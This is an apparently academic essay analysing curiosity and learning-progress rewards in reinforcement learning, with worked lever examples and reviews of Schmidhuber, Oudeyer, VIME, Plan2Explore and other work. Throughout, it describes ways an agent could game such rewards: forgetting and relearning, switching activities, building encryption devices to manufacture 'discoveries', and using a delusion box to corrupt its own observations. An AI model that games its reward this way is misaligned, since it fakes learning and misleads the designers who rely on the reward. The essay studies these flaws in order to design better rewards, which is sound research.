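The plain difference on a fixed test is therefore the better reward for curiosity, but someone has to supply the test. An agent exploring an unfamiliar place has no examples of what it has yet to find, and it gets no reward for learning about things the test leaves out. If engineers collect the test set with a random policy, it will mostly contain situations that are easy to reach. Designers have usually measured progress on the agent's own experience instead.

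### Progress on the latest example

The simplest substitute is to measure the model's error on the latest observation before and after it trains on that observation. These rewards don't cancel as they do on a fixed test, because each one concerns a different observation. When the agent pulls lever C, the program finds no change in the prediction for C and doesn't measure the damage to the prediction for A. The next pull of A then earns a reward for relearning A.

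This measure may not even exclude noise. Consider a predictor that moves a fixed fraction α of the way from its prediction to each outcome. The squared error on that outcome falls to (1 − α)² of its former value, so the measured progress is

(2α − α²) × squared error

This reward is the prediction-error reward multiplied by a constant. In the three-lever example, one pull of A halves the squared error, which corresponds to α of about 0.29. The example assumes the model leaves its prediction for the random lever B at 0.5. If the model instead adjusted that prediction at the same rate, 20 pulls of B would yield a total reward of about 2.9 on average, compared with 1 for learning A. Each adjustment moves the prediction closer to the last outcome but makes it no better for the next one. This may help explain why one-step progress did worse than random moves in Bhaskara and Wang's grid test.

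### Two rewards from 1991

In the second of his 1991 papers, Schmidhuber proposed two measures that are more elaborate. The first uses a separate confidence module, which learns how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation, either by counting failures or by estimating the expected size of the error. After each step, the program updates the module and rewards the agent for the change in the module's estimate. The change can be positive or negative, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of future changes.

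If the module keeps a separate estimate for each situation, this reward works much like a fixed test. The estimate for lever A changes only when the agent pulls A, so the rewards from A add up to the first estimated error minus the last. When the agent alternates C and A, the model's error on A is 1 at every pull, so a module that starts with an estimate of 1 never changes it, and the agent gets no reward. If the agent has already learned A, pulling C has no immediate penalty, but on the next pull of A the error is larger than the module estimated, and the reward is negative.

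The rewards no longer cancel exactly if the module is a neural network, because training it on one situation can change its estimates for others, and the program doesn't reward or penalise the agent for those changes. An agent could then gain by visiting places that raise the estimated error for A before returning to A, and would lose by visiting places that lower the estimate.

Schmidhuber's other proposal measures changes in the predictions themselves. A network learns to forecast how far training will move the world model's output in a given situation, and the reward is the absolute value of that forecast. Noise produces little reward because random outcomes move the prediction up as often as down, so the forecast averages out to zero. But the absolute value discards the direction of the change, and a prediction that keeps moving the same way keeps producing reward. When the agent alternates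 C and A, each pull of A moves the predicted brightness from 0 to about 0.29. Ten such pulls earn about 2.9 if the forecasts are accurate, whereas learning A properly, which moves the prediction from 0 to 1, earns only 1.

Schmidhuber tested the confidence-based reward in a simulated two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Neural networks implemented the world model, the confidence module and the policy, and estimated each action's value. He measured the world model's squared error on the deterministic reactions alone. This error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve.

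The test used the right measure, because it tracked what the model had learned and excluded noise. But "up to ten times" is the best case, and random search was the only comparison. The paper gives no information about forgetting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent ever lost and relearned the same predictions.

### Comparing errors over time

A robot rarely meets the same situation twice, so some designers compared its average error now with its average error a little earlier. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that this comparison can reward a change of activity as if it were learning. Suppose a robot's error is steady at 0.8 when it tries to grip objects and at 0.1 when it watches a slow-moving toy. Switching from gripping to watching lowers the error by 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. They warn that this reward may exceed what the robot could get by improving at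 either activity, and that it may then concentrate on switching.

Switching back would raise the error by 0.7 and bring an equal penalty, so a robot whose penalties count toward its total reward can't earn much by going back and forth. It can still end up doing the easiest activity, even if it has nothing to learn there. If the program replaced negative rewards with zero, the robot would earn 0.7 on every round trip.

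Oudeyer and colleagues' solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only between similar situations. The program starts with a single region that covers every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected a set number of examples, the program splits it in two at the value of one variable that best separates examples with different outcomes. The program keeps a separate list of errors for each region and measures learning progress there as the fall in average error between two overlapping stretches of the list, typically 15 examples apart. Averaging makes the measure less sensitive to a single lucky or unlucky outcome.

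Each region also has its own predictor, which trains only on that region's examples. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this design to avoid the forgetting typical of a single network trained on many kinds of situation. Once levers A and C were in different regions, pulling C could no longer affect the prediction for A. In their experiments the protection against forgetting was even stronger, because the predictors stored examples and looked up the nearest ones. But regions take time to divide, and until then, a region that mixes hard and easy situations can still reward the robot for moving between them.

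The first test of the method used a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to the robot's sounds. At some pitches the toy moved at random, at others it jumped to the robot, and at the rest it stayed still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot soon concentrated on making the toy jump, which was easy to predict. It then moved on to the pitches that kept the toy still, and rarely made the toy move at random.

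The researchers tested the predictor on separate recordings of the situations in which the toy stayed still to measure learning. Over 100 repetitions, the curious robot's error levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than a randomly acting robot's, and at a slightly lower value. A robot that sought the largest errors spent its time in uninteresting situations. These results are good evidence that rewarding learning progress measured by region keeps a robot away from noise.

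The better-known experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg to bash things, and crouch to bite. It could bite one toy and bash another, but it started with no information about which action worked on which. In one run, the robot first looked around, then bit in all directions, then bashed in all directions. Later it looked closely at one toy, bit the toy that could be bitten, and finally bashed the other.

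A run with the real robot took several hours, so the researchers trained a simulation on its recorded actions and ran the experiment there 200 times. The simulated robot had a period of repeated successful biting in every run, and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. The full sequence, from looking around through aimless actions to well-aimed ones, appeared in 34% of runs. These figures describe the order of the robot's behaviour and don't measure how accurate its predictor became.

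Neither experiment tests whether a policy would damage its predictor to earn reward later. The predictors were separate, each robot chose its actions only for the next reward, and the toys on the play mat returned to rest after every action.

### Counting change in either direction

When an agent forgets something for other reasons, a signed progress reward becomes negative as the agent's error rises, so the agent may avoid the situation it needs to practise. One solution is to reward the size of the change regardless of its direction. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) did this in *CURIOUS*, which trains a simulated robot arm on several kinds of task. The agent practises a task more often when its success at that task has recently improved or worsened, so it returns to tasks it is forgetting.

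CURIOUS tracks success at tasks rather than the accuracy of a world model, but the same idea applies to prediction errors. But an agent could then earn reward for forgetting as well as for recovering what it forgot. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* that taking the absolute value of a progress measure requires care, since designers probably don't want to reward an agent when its predictions get worse.

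The table compares the total reward each measure gives for 20 pulls in the three-lever example. One-step progress compares the error before and after training, but only for the lever just pulled. The absolute change adds up the changes in error on every lever, counting increases and decreases alike. The last column gives the drop in total error on a fixed test that includes all three levers.

| 20 pulls | One-step progress | Absolute change | Drop on a fixed test |
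|---|---|---|---|
| A every time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, C, A and so on | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

With one-step progress, each of the ten pulls of A earns 0.5 for cutting the error from 1 to 0.5. The absolute change also gives 0.5 for each pull of C except the first, when there is nothing yet to forget. An agent that started with A and ended with C would earn the maximum of 10, yet its model would retain nothing about A. Only the fixed test gives the highest total to the agent that learns A.

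An agent that chooses by past averages, as CURIOUS does when it selects tasks, may not discover this strategy, because it would need to connect practice on one task with a later change on another. A program that credits each action with the total change it causes across all tasks would reward pulling C immediately.

Linke and colleagues nevertheless give a good argument for measuring the amount of learning instead of improvement. If a sensor's average reading drifts slowly, a predictor that keeps up with the drift keeps learning, but its error stays about level, so a signed measure of improvement shows no progress. An agent rewarded for that measure would have little reason to keep checking the sensor. A reward based on how far the predictor's weights move would give the agent a steady reason to do so.

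The comparison covered 14 intrinsic rewards and more than 50,000 combinations of reward and settings, each run 200 times. In every problem, the agent chose which of several number sequences to sample, and a separate predictor estimated the average of each. In one problem, two sequences were pure noise around a fixed average, one drifted and one stayed constant.

Linke and colleagues found that simple rewards for the amount of learning were the most reliable, provided that each predictor was "introspective", meaning that it slowed its own learning when it could make no progress. They used Autostep, which raises a predictor's learning rate when successive errors have the same sign and lowers it when the signs alternate. The signs alternate on noise, so the predictor nearly stops learning and the reward disappears. They conclude that designers should fix a poor learner instead of building a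 reward that compensates for it.

Each sequence had its own predictor, so training on one could not make another worse, and the study could not detect an incentive to cause forgetting. Autostep might not remove that incentive safely. If two levers shared a weight but had different correct answers, alternating between them would produce errors of alternating sign, as noise does. Autostep would then slow the learning and reduce the reward, but the model would settle between the two answers and be wrong about both.

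### Keeping an older model for comparison

Another approach is to save a copy of the world model and compare its error with the current model's on each new observation. The reward is the old model's error minus the current model's. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) uses an old model whose weights slowly follow those of the current one. Comparing models that are many updates apart reduces the influence of any single outcome, and noise produces little reward because both models predict it about equally badly.

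Comparing the old model with the current one can penalise forgetting. If the agent has learned A, pulls C and then returns to A straight away, the old model predicts A better than the current one, and the reward is negative. But the program tests the two models only on what the agent has just observed, so the agent can avoid the penalty by delaying its return until the old model has forgotten A too.

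Suppose the old model is always three updates behind the current one, and the program measures the current model's error after training it on the new observation. An agent that pulls A 20 times earns 3 in total, because the comparison counts each improvement three times. An agent that repeatedly pulls A four times and then C three times earns about 7.7. The first pull of C erases what the current model has learned about A, and after the next two, the old model has lost it too by the time the agent returns to A. The pulls of C bring no penalty, because both models predict C perfectly.

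A longer delay makes the agent wait longer but doesn't close the gap. Engineers could close it by testing both models at every update on a fixed set of observations that includes ones the agent is avoiding, though they would again need to decide what belongs in the set. A replay memory that prevents the forgetting would also work.

### Predicting the old model's error

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that Hou and colleagues tested against Mavor-Parker and colleagues' variance subtraction, replaces the old model with an error model. This second network learns to predict how large the old model's error would have been for a given observation and action. The reward is

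r = g(o, a) − log(current error)

where g(o, a) is the error model's prediction for observation o and action a, also on a logarithmic scale. The current error is the mean squared error before the world model trains on the new observation. The program updates both networks at regular intervals. The error model trains on a short queue of recent errors, which held 100 steps in the maze experiment, and the agent gets no curiosity reward until the queue is full.

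Hou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain. The reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and the reverse also holds under a further condition. They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but with only a lower bound, one experience could still bring a larger reward than another and less information gain.

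The assumptions matter even more when a policy damages its model. The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. It also assumes that the updated model fits the data at least as well, on average, as the models a probabilistic learner would consider likely after seeing the data. In practice, Hou and colleagues choose the best-fitting model. Under these assumptions the reward can never be negative, because information gain never is. The proof therefore doesn't cover a real network that has forgotten something, since its reward can be negative.

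A second theorem is meant to show why the program should predict the old model's expected error instead of running one saved model. The argument is that a single old model might fit the new data better than the updated one, making the reward negative even though the agent has gained information. This can't happen if the updated model is the best-fitting one, as it is in the recommended version. Predicting the expected error may still help average out noise, but the theorem doesn't show that it is necessary.

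The experiments are more persuasive than the proofs. In the task with predictable and random image pairs, the rewards for both kinds fell to zero within about 150 training steps, much sooner than with variance subtraction. In a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states, the agent visited an average of 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when choosing to stand still produced a random picture. Both were the best results of any method tested, but another method did slightly better in the maze without noise.

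The same pattern appeared in the simulated car task, where the agent reached 76.5% of the combinations of position and speed without noise and 67.0% with it. Four of the six other methods reached more combinations than the agent without noise, but none did with noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent earned points within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Hou and colleagues measured exploration and game scores, so these results are evidence of resistance to noise but not of an accurate world model.

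Each pull of the predictable lever A halves the squared error, which lowers its natural logarithm by 0.69. Going from an error of 0.002 to 0.001 therefore gives the same reward as going from 1 to 0.5, and the reward doesn't fade until the model stops improving. Real networks do stop improving, as the predictable image pairs showed, but the agent may meanwhile spend time perfecting predictions that are already good enough.

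If the error model kept a separate running average for each lever, it would learn to predict the recurring error on A, so alternating C and A would earn little, as with variance subtraction. As with Schmidhuber's confidence module, the agent would also receive a penalty for returning to A after damaging a good prediction. However, a network trained only on the last 100 steps might lose its estimate for A while the agent was elsewhere. If the estimate had risen by the time the agent returned, the penalty would be smaller, and the agent could then earn reward for learning A again.

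### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) later proposed measuring progress on everything the agent has observed. He treats prediction as a form of data compression. A program that predicts observations well can store them in fewer bits, because it needs to record only what it predicts wrongly. His example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes a few symbols to write down and greatly shortens any record of falling apples.

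The reward is the number of bits saved when the agent finds a better way to compress its history:

r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to encode the history. In another version, C also includes the time the program takes to reproduce the history. Schmidhuber stresses that the old and new compressors must be tested on the same data. This avoids the problem Oudeyer and colleagues found in comparing errors from different activities. The agent doesn't earn reward for long from a dark room, which it soon compresses as far as possible, or from a screen of white noise, which it can't compress at all.

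The agent has to keep its entire history for this to work. Schmidhuber argues that this is more practical than it sounds, estimating that half of a human brain's storage could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. A neural network can still forget how to predict the stored data, but testing it on the whole history exposes the loss and reduces the reward. The tests take a lot of computation, and in the same paper he leaves open the question of when progress can be measured accurately without repeating them. He also lets the compressor run separately from the policy, so a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it.

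The history grows, unlike a fixed test. Without discounting, the agent's total reward is the number of bits needed to encode its observations when they first arrived, minus the number needed at the end. The agent can therefore get more reward by finding or producing data that look random at first but turn out to have a simple explanation.

### Manufactured discoveries

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed it as a goal for advanced AI systems, arguing that it would lead them to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI safety, objected in the questions afterwards that an agent could get far more reward by building a device that encrypts a simple sequence with a secret key and later reveals the key.

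Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 128-bit key. The result looks random, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the agent can store the same data as the key plus a short instruction, and it earns a reward of nearly a million bits. It can then have the device choose a new key and start again. The device must choose the key and keep it hidden until then, because an agent that already had the key could compress the data from the start and earn nothing.

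The agent can't earn more reward by revealing a secret slowly, only by making more secrets. It can save the million bits only once, whether it learns the key all at once or in stages, and with discounting it prefers to get the reward early.

This differs from damaging a model, because the agent forgets nothing and ends with a well-compressed record of the past. But it keeps itself ignorant of things it could have known, and it spends its time learning about keys that carry no information about the world outside the device. Checking for forgetting would not detect the problem. A fixed test that left out the device's output would not reward decoding it, but it also would not reward a real discovery outside the test.

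Schmidhuber doesn't appear to have published a reply to Yudkowsky, but his 2008 paper already treats creating new regularities as one purpose of the reward. It says artists and scientists are rewarded for creating data with patterns that no one has noticed before, as well as for finding such patterns. The two disagree over whether a regularity is worth learning just because it is new to the agent. The bit count can't distinguish an encrypted row of zeros from a law of physics that saves the same amount of storage.

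The objection assumes that the agent can plan and build the device, and that its learner can use the key. A neural network trained by gradient descent would probably not learn to decrypt a modern cipher from examples. A simpler device would suit an agent with such a network better, such as one that kept producing new levers, each with its own fixed brightness for the model to learn.

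## Information gain in theory and in neural networks

An information-gain reward depends on how much the learner's beliefs about the world's rules change, rather than on its prediction error or the fall in that error. An ideal learner gets no reward from noise it has already modeled correctly, and it can't expect to gain any by forgetting and relearning. Neural networks only approximate such a learner, and the usual approximations lose some of this protection.

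### Beliefs before and after an observation

A probabilistic learner gives each of its hypotheses about the world a probability. Its probabilities before an observation are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. To get from one to the other, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. Written out for a list of hypotheses, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures information gain is

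gain = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior), summed over the hypotheses

Suppose a lever turns on a lamp either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and the learner thinks these two rules equally likely. The agent pulls the lever and the lamp comes on. The learner now gives the rules probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gain is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

If the lamp stays off at the next pull, the two observations cancel out and the learner goes back to a probability of 0.5 for each rule. That change of belief also counts as a gain, of about 0.74 bits. The agent has earned 1.27 bits in total, although the learner started with only one bit of uncertainty and still has all of it.

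Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, show the same effect over 1,000 observations. Their learner estimated the probabilities of three outcomes, starting from a fairly firm belief that they were equally likely. The true probabilities were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence between the learner's current and original beliefs went up and down, so the two quantities can end up far apart.

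### Why an exact learner gains nothing by staying wrong

An agent can't count on its second observation cancelling out the first. After the lamp has come on once, the agent expects it to come on again with probability 0.82 and to stay off with probability 0.18. Another "on" would bring only about 0.10 bits, and the second pull brings about 0.21 bits on average across both outcomes. The expected total for both pulls is 0.74 bits, less than the one bit of initial uncertainty.

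Sun and colleagues prove that expected gains always add up in this way. If the agent has a history h and later a longer history h′, and will go on to an even longer one h″, then

expected gain from h to h″ = gain from h to h′ + expected gain from h′ to h″

The proof relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the average of the posteriors the learner might reach, weighted by how likely the learner thinks each one is, equals its current belief. In the example, the learner currently gives the first rule a probability of 0.9. A second "on", which it expects with probability 0.82, would raise this to 0.988, and an "off", which it expects with probability 0.18, would lower it to 0.5. The weighted average is 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9.

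The expected total over a whole run is the mutual information between the true hypothesis Θ and the data:

I(Θ; data) = H(Θ) − H(Θ | data) ≤ H(Θ)

H(Θ) is the learner's uncertainty at the start, and H(Θ | data) is the uncertainty it expects to have left at the end. If the set of hypotheses is countable, H(Θ | data) can't be negative, so no policy can expect to earn more than H(Θ) in total reward, however long it runs.

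Suppose lever A either always turns the lamp on or always leaves it off. The learner thinks these rules equally likely and already knows how levers B and C behave. The agent earns one bit the first time it pulls A and nothing from A afterwards. Pulling C adds an observation to the history but doesn't remove any, so the learner still knows the rule for A. Every schedule of 20 pulls that includes A therefore earns exactly one bit, and pulling C can't increase that total.

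Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, had already combined this reward with reinforcement learning. They proposed that an agent trying to learn the statistics of a partly random environment as fast as possible should choose action sequences that maximise expected information gain.

Sun and colleagues work out the best such policy for an agent with a fixed number of steps. The value of an action is its expected information gain plus the value of the situation it leads to, so an action that teaches the agent nothing can be worthwhile if it leads somewhere informative. The calculation soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With four actions and ten possible observations, looking ten steps ahead means considering about 10¹⁶ sequences.

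### Knowledge-seeking agents

Some theorists have studied this goal in agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI, the best-known of these agents, considers every computable environment and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward, so someone has to supply that reward. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent that doesn't need this, because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

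The early knowledge-seeking agents maximised entropy, so they sought observations they had considered improbable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that this is the same as seeking information if every hypothesis is deterministic, because an unexpected observation then always eliminates hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that in deterministic computable environments, entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both eventually do as well as the best possible policy. In random environments, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent.

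Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain. They show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, compares the two kinds of agent in a grid world. A tile next to the starting square produces random signals, each less likely than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile. The information-seeking agent ignored it, because watching would not have changed its beliefs.

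Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that can choose its own observations using a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it. An ordinary reward-seeking agent would program the box to show the maximum reward at every step. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would program it to show something predictable. The optimal knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box, because a program it wrote itself can't tell it anything new about the world, and using the box would block observations that could.

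This case most resembles a policy that corrupts its learner's data, and the knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to do it. Ring and Orseau argue for this result but don't prove it as a theorem, and it concerns an entropy-seeking agent in a world that is a deterministic program. They also let the environment rewrite the agent's code, and conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended, although the danger makes it more timid.

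### Endless facts and missing hypotheses

The limit on total gain doesn't help much if the world contains a vast number of facts that nobody needs. The digits in a printed book of random numbers are fixed, unlike the tosses of a coin known to be fair, so an agent can learn them. If its hypotheses cover the book's contents, each digit yields about 3.3 bits, and a million digits yield about 3.3 million. Settling a yes-or-no question in physics yields only one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. An agent that read the book would end up with accurate beliefs, but it would have spent its time learning useless digits.

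A single coin of unknown bias can also keep producing reward forever. Sun and colleagues point out that the expected total gain grows without limit as tosses increase, because the learner can always estimate the bias more precisely. If all biases are equally likely at first, the expected gain is about 2.7 bits after 100 tosses and about 6 after 10,000. The gain per toss soon becomes tiny, so the agent would switch to almost any other source of reward. But Sun and colleagues also construct a world that keeps adding levers with more and more possible outcomes, where the expected total is infinite even with discounting. They conclude that the amount of information in the environment, or its rate of growth, has to be bounded.

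The other difficulty is that the limit on total gain is an average over the worlds the learner considers possible. Sun and colleagues note that the learner's hypotheses need not match the real world, though they affect how well it learns. If all of its hypotheses are wrong, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold, even if the learner applies Bayes' rule exactly.

Consider again the learner with two hypotheses, that its lever works nine times in ten or one time in ten. Suppose the lamp really depends on a switch that the agent can set before each pull, and neither hypothesis includes the switch. The agent can then make the lamp alternate between on and off. Each pair of pulls earns 1.27 bits and returns the learner to its original belief, even though it has forgotten nothing. After 20 pulls, the agent has earned 12.7 bits and the learner is as uncertain as before. A policy trained by trial and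 error could learn to do this from the rewards alone, without representing the learner's hypotheses. If the learner's hypotheses included the switch, it would soon learn the rule and the rewards would stop.

### Approximate beliefs in VIME

*VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates information gain for a neural network. The exact probability distribution over thousands of weights is too complicated to calculate, so the network stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight and treats the weights as independent. A large standard deviation means high uncertainty about that weight.

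In most of the tasks, training runs in rounds of 5,000 steps. For each observation, the program calculates how one small update on that observation alone would change the means and standard deviations. The reward is the divergence between the updated belief and the current one, divided by a typical divergence from earlier runs. The program uses these trial updates only to compute the reward. It then trains the network on random samples from a store of past observations, and trains the policy on the rewards.

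For a weight whose standard deviation σ stays the same, the divergence is

(change in mean)² / 2σ², in nats

Because the change is squared, the reward is never negative, and the agent earns as much when a weight moves away from the right value as when it moves towards it. If training on lever C made the network forget the rule for A, the agent could learn that rule repeatedly. There is only one bit to learn about A, but an agent that alternated C and A would earn ten bits from the ten pulls of A.

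The forgetting itself could earn even more. Suppose that pulling A makes the learner 99% sure of the rule, and that pulling C returns it to 50%. Learning the rule brings 0.92 bits, and forgetting it brings 2.33 bits, because a confident belief has to change a lot to return to 50%. If both changes are rewarded, 20 alternating pulls starting with C would earn about 30 bits.

Houthooft and colleagues relate their reward to Schmidhuber's compression progress. If the network's approximate belief equals the exact posterior, compression progress is the same divergence they use as a reward, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two in their experiments. A network that forgets does not meet this condition. Its compression progress is negative when its new belief is further from the correct posterior than its old one, while the divergence is positive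 whenever the belief changes.

The store of past observations gives the network some protection. It holds 100,000 steps, so an observation stays in it for 20 rounds. (For the hardest task, the store and the rounds were both ten times larger.) But the network trains on only 5,000 random draws per round. Once the store is full, the network uses each observation about once on average before it leaves the store, and never uses about 37% of them. Similar observations can make up for this, but less so in places the agent rarely visits.

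The training target also depends only on the store and the original prior. Once the last observation of lever A leaves the store, the target contains no evidence about A. The network's weights may still encode the rule, because training continues from them, but a learner that fitted the target perfectly would return to its original uncertainty about A. The table shows the most reward an agent could then get from 20 pulls of lever A if it applied Bayes' rule to a limited number of recent observations.

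| Observations the learner keeps | Most reward from A |
|---|---|
| All | 1 bit |
| Last 9 | 2 bits |
| Last 4 | 4 bits |
| Last 1 | 10 bits |

A store as large as VIME's slows this cycle, and the training schedule makes the cycle hard for the policy to learn. The network doesn't change during a round, so pulling C can't raise the reward for pulling A until a later round. Each run lasts at most 500 steps, and an action gets credit only for rewards within its own run, so pulling C would get no credit for that increase. VIME could reward an agent for returning to something its network had forgotten, but it is unlikely to teach the agent to cause the forgetting.

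Dividing each divergence by a typical earlier one removes the limit on total reward, even if the network never forgets. When the network has learned most of what it can, the divergences and the divisor are both small, so an average observation still earns a reward of about 1. Houthooft and colleagues reason that the differences between observations disappear once the network has learned everything, so the reward would no longer steer the policy toward any of them. But a network that keeps adjusting to random outcomes may never reach that point, and noise would then earn more reward than observations the network predicts perfectly.

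VIME helped agents explore in three simulated control tasks, which the researchers changed so that the agent received a reward only on reaching a goal, such as driving a car out of a valley. VIME's agents reached the goal in most cases. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. The researchers measured task reward and did not report whether the network forgot anything or how the agents behaved near a source of noise.

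They also gave a small network data from outside its training range. The divergence jumped and then faded as the network learned, which is how a curiosity reward should respond to something new. Returning to the original data afterwards would have shown whether the reward also responded to data the network had forgotten.

### Disagreement between networks

Another way to estimate information gain is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. Each network acts as one hypothesis about the world, so an observation that the networks predict differently should rule some of them out. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (2021) describes the variance among such predictors as an approximation of Bayesian surprise, another name for information gain. Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore uses this kind of estimate as a reward.

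The reward lasts only as long as the networks' predictions differ. At first they differ because the networks start with different random weights. Nothing has corrected these differences in places the agent has never visited, so the reward leads the agent there. Training on the same observations then brings the predictions together. This happens even when outcomes are noisy, because networks that predict the average outcome all converge on the same average.

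The networks' predictions don't settle completely if each network keeps adjusting to its own stream of examples. Suppose several networks predict a lamp that comes on half the time, and each moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards every outcome it trains on. If the networks draw different examples, their predictions keep scattering around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.013. This is small compared with the lamp's own variance of 0.25, but it persists and could still attract an agent that has nothing else to learn. Training all the networks on identical examples or slowing their learning over time removes the disagreement.

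Forgetting sometimes brings back the disagreement between networks. Suppose five networks have learned that lever A gives a brightness of 1, and training on C then disturbs their predictions. If they now predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, their variance is 0.08 and the agent earns reward for returning to A. A policy with a long enough horizon could learn to cause such disturbances. If all five predict 0 instead, each has a squared error of 1 but the variance is zero, so the agent has no incentive to cause or repair this kind of forgetting.

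Disagreement between networks can't show whether they are all correct or all wrong in the same way. Networks with the same design and training data are likely to share some mistakes. A large replay memory helps in the same way as it does with a single network.

### Divergence over the current state

Some systems compute a divergence that looks like information gain but isn't about the world's rules. Dreamer is a family of agents whose world model compresses each observation into a short code, the latent state, and learns to predict the next one. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, give a Dreamer agent the reward

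r = KL( state inferred after seeing the observation ‖ state predicted beforehand )

and call it information gain. Both distributions describe the agent's situation at that moment. Neither is a belief about how the environment works.

A fair coin shows the difference. Before each toss, the model gives heads and tails equal probability, and afterwards it assigns probability one to the side that came up. The divergence is one bit for every toss, even after the model has learned that the coin is fair. When the observation fully determines the state, this reward equals the state's surprisal. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) uses the same formula for a simulated ground vehicle and more accurately describes it as measuring the model's "surprise or prediction error".

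In Chakraborty's system, the world model is also trained to minimize this divergence. The agent can therefore earn reward from noise and from forgetting, as it can under Schmidhuber's 1991 prediction-error reward. The bonus can still help the agent explore. In a simulated building with little randomness, removing it from Chakraborty's vehicle cut an exploration score from 210 to 130.

Mantiuk and colleagues also tested a simpler agent that kept a table of how often each action had led to each result. Its reward was the expected change in its predictions after one more observation, which is much closer to true information gain. Over 10,000 steps on a grid with walls, ice and lava, it explored more thoroughly than agents with the other rewards. But it often slid into the lava while learning how it moved on the ice. The probabilities of random movements take many trials to learn, like the bias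 of a coin, so an agent can keep earning small rewards on the ice for a long time. The reward doesn't account for danger unless the designers build that in.

### Information gain from a frozen predictor

Elmoznino and colleagues ask how much of the true information gain an agent can recover from a network's predictions alone. Their predictor is a sequence model, the type of network behind language models. They train it on many environments with random actions, then freeze its weights. The frozen model still learns about a new environment from the observations in its input, a process they call in-context learning. They then train a policy to collect observations across many such environments.

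A perfect learner's expected surprisal consists only of information gain and noise. For a real network, Elmoznino and colleagues add a third term:

expected surprisal = information gain + noise entropy + KL(ideal prediction ‖ network's prediction)

The third term covers mistakes that an ideal learner with the same data would not make. The reward is therefore higher in situations that the network predicts badly, even if its input already contains the data that would correct it.

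No reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the information gain on average in every environment. The proof uses an environment with two states that switches between them with probability θ at each step. In one version, the agent knows that θ is 0.25. In another, θ is either 0.05 or 0.45, with equal probability. The chance of a switch at the next step is 0.25 in both versions, so any reward based on that one prediction has the same average value. But the average information gain from watching one step is zero in the first version and about 0.17 bits in the second.

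A reward that used longer sequences could distinguish these two worlds. But for any finite length, there are two other sets of beliefs about θ that give every sequence of that length the same probability and still lead to different information gains. The theorem rules out a reward that matches information gain perfectly in every environment. It doesn't establish how large the mismatch must be, so an imperfect reward may still be good enough to use.

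They propose a reward of their own, which measures how much an observation helps the model to predict everything that follows in the episode. The program computes each later prediction twice, once with the observation in the input and once with the observation masked, and adds up the improvements. On average,

reward = information gain + link to the next state − information repeated later

The last term shrinks as the episode gets longer. The link to the next state remains, because seeing the current state helps to predict the next one, even for a learner that already knows all the rules. If a lamp has a one-in-ten chance of switching at each step, seeing it now reduces the chance of a wrong guess about its next state from 18% to 10%, a gain of about 0.21 bits. An agent could earn that at almost every step without learning anything about how the lamp works.

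The link disappears in what statisticians call experimental design, where each result depends on the chosen action and the hidden rules but not on the state that earlier actions left behind, as in a series of separate laboratory tests. There, the proposed reward is on average no more than the information gain and approaches it as episodes get longer. Learning progress, measured as the improvement in predicting the same result again, is on average no less than the information gain. It also approaches the gain as data accumulate, but only because both fall to zero.

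Oddly, the proposed reward counts knowledge only if it helps predict what the agent later observes. If the agent pulls lever A once and then only C, knowing the rule for A never improves a later prediction, so the pull gets no reward. If the agent pulls A twice, the first pull gets the full bit.

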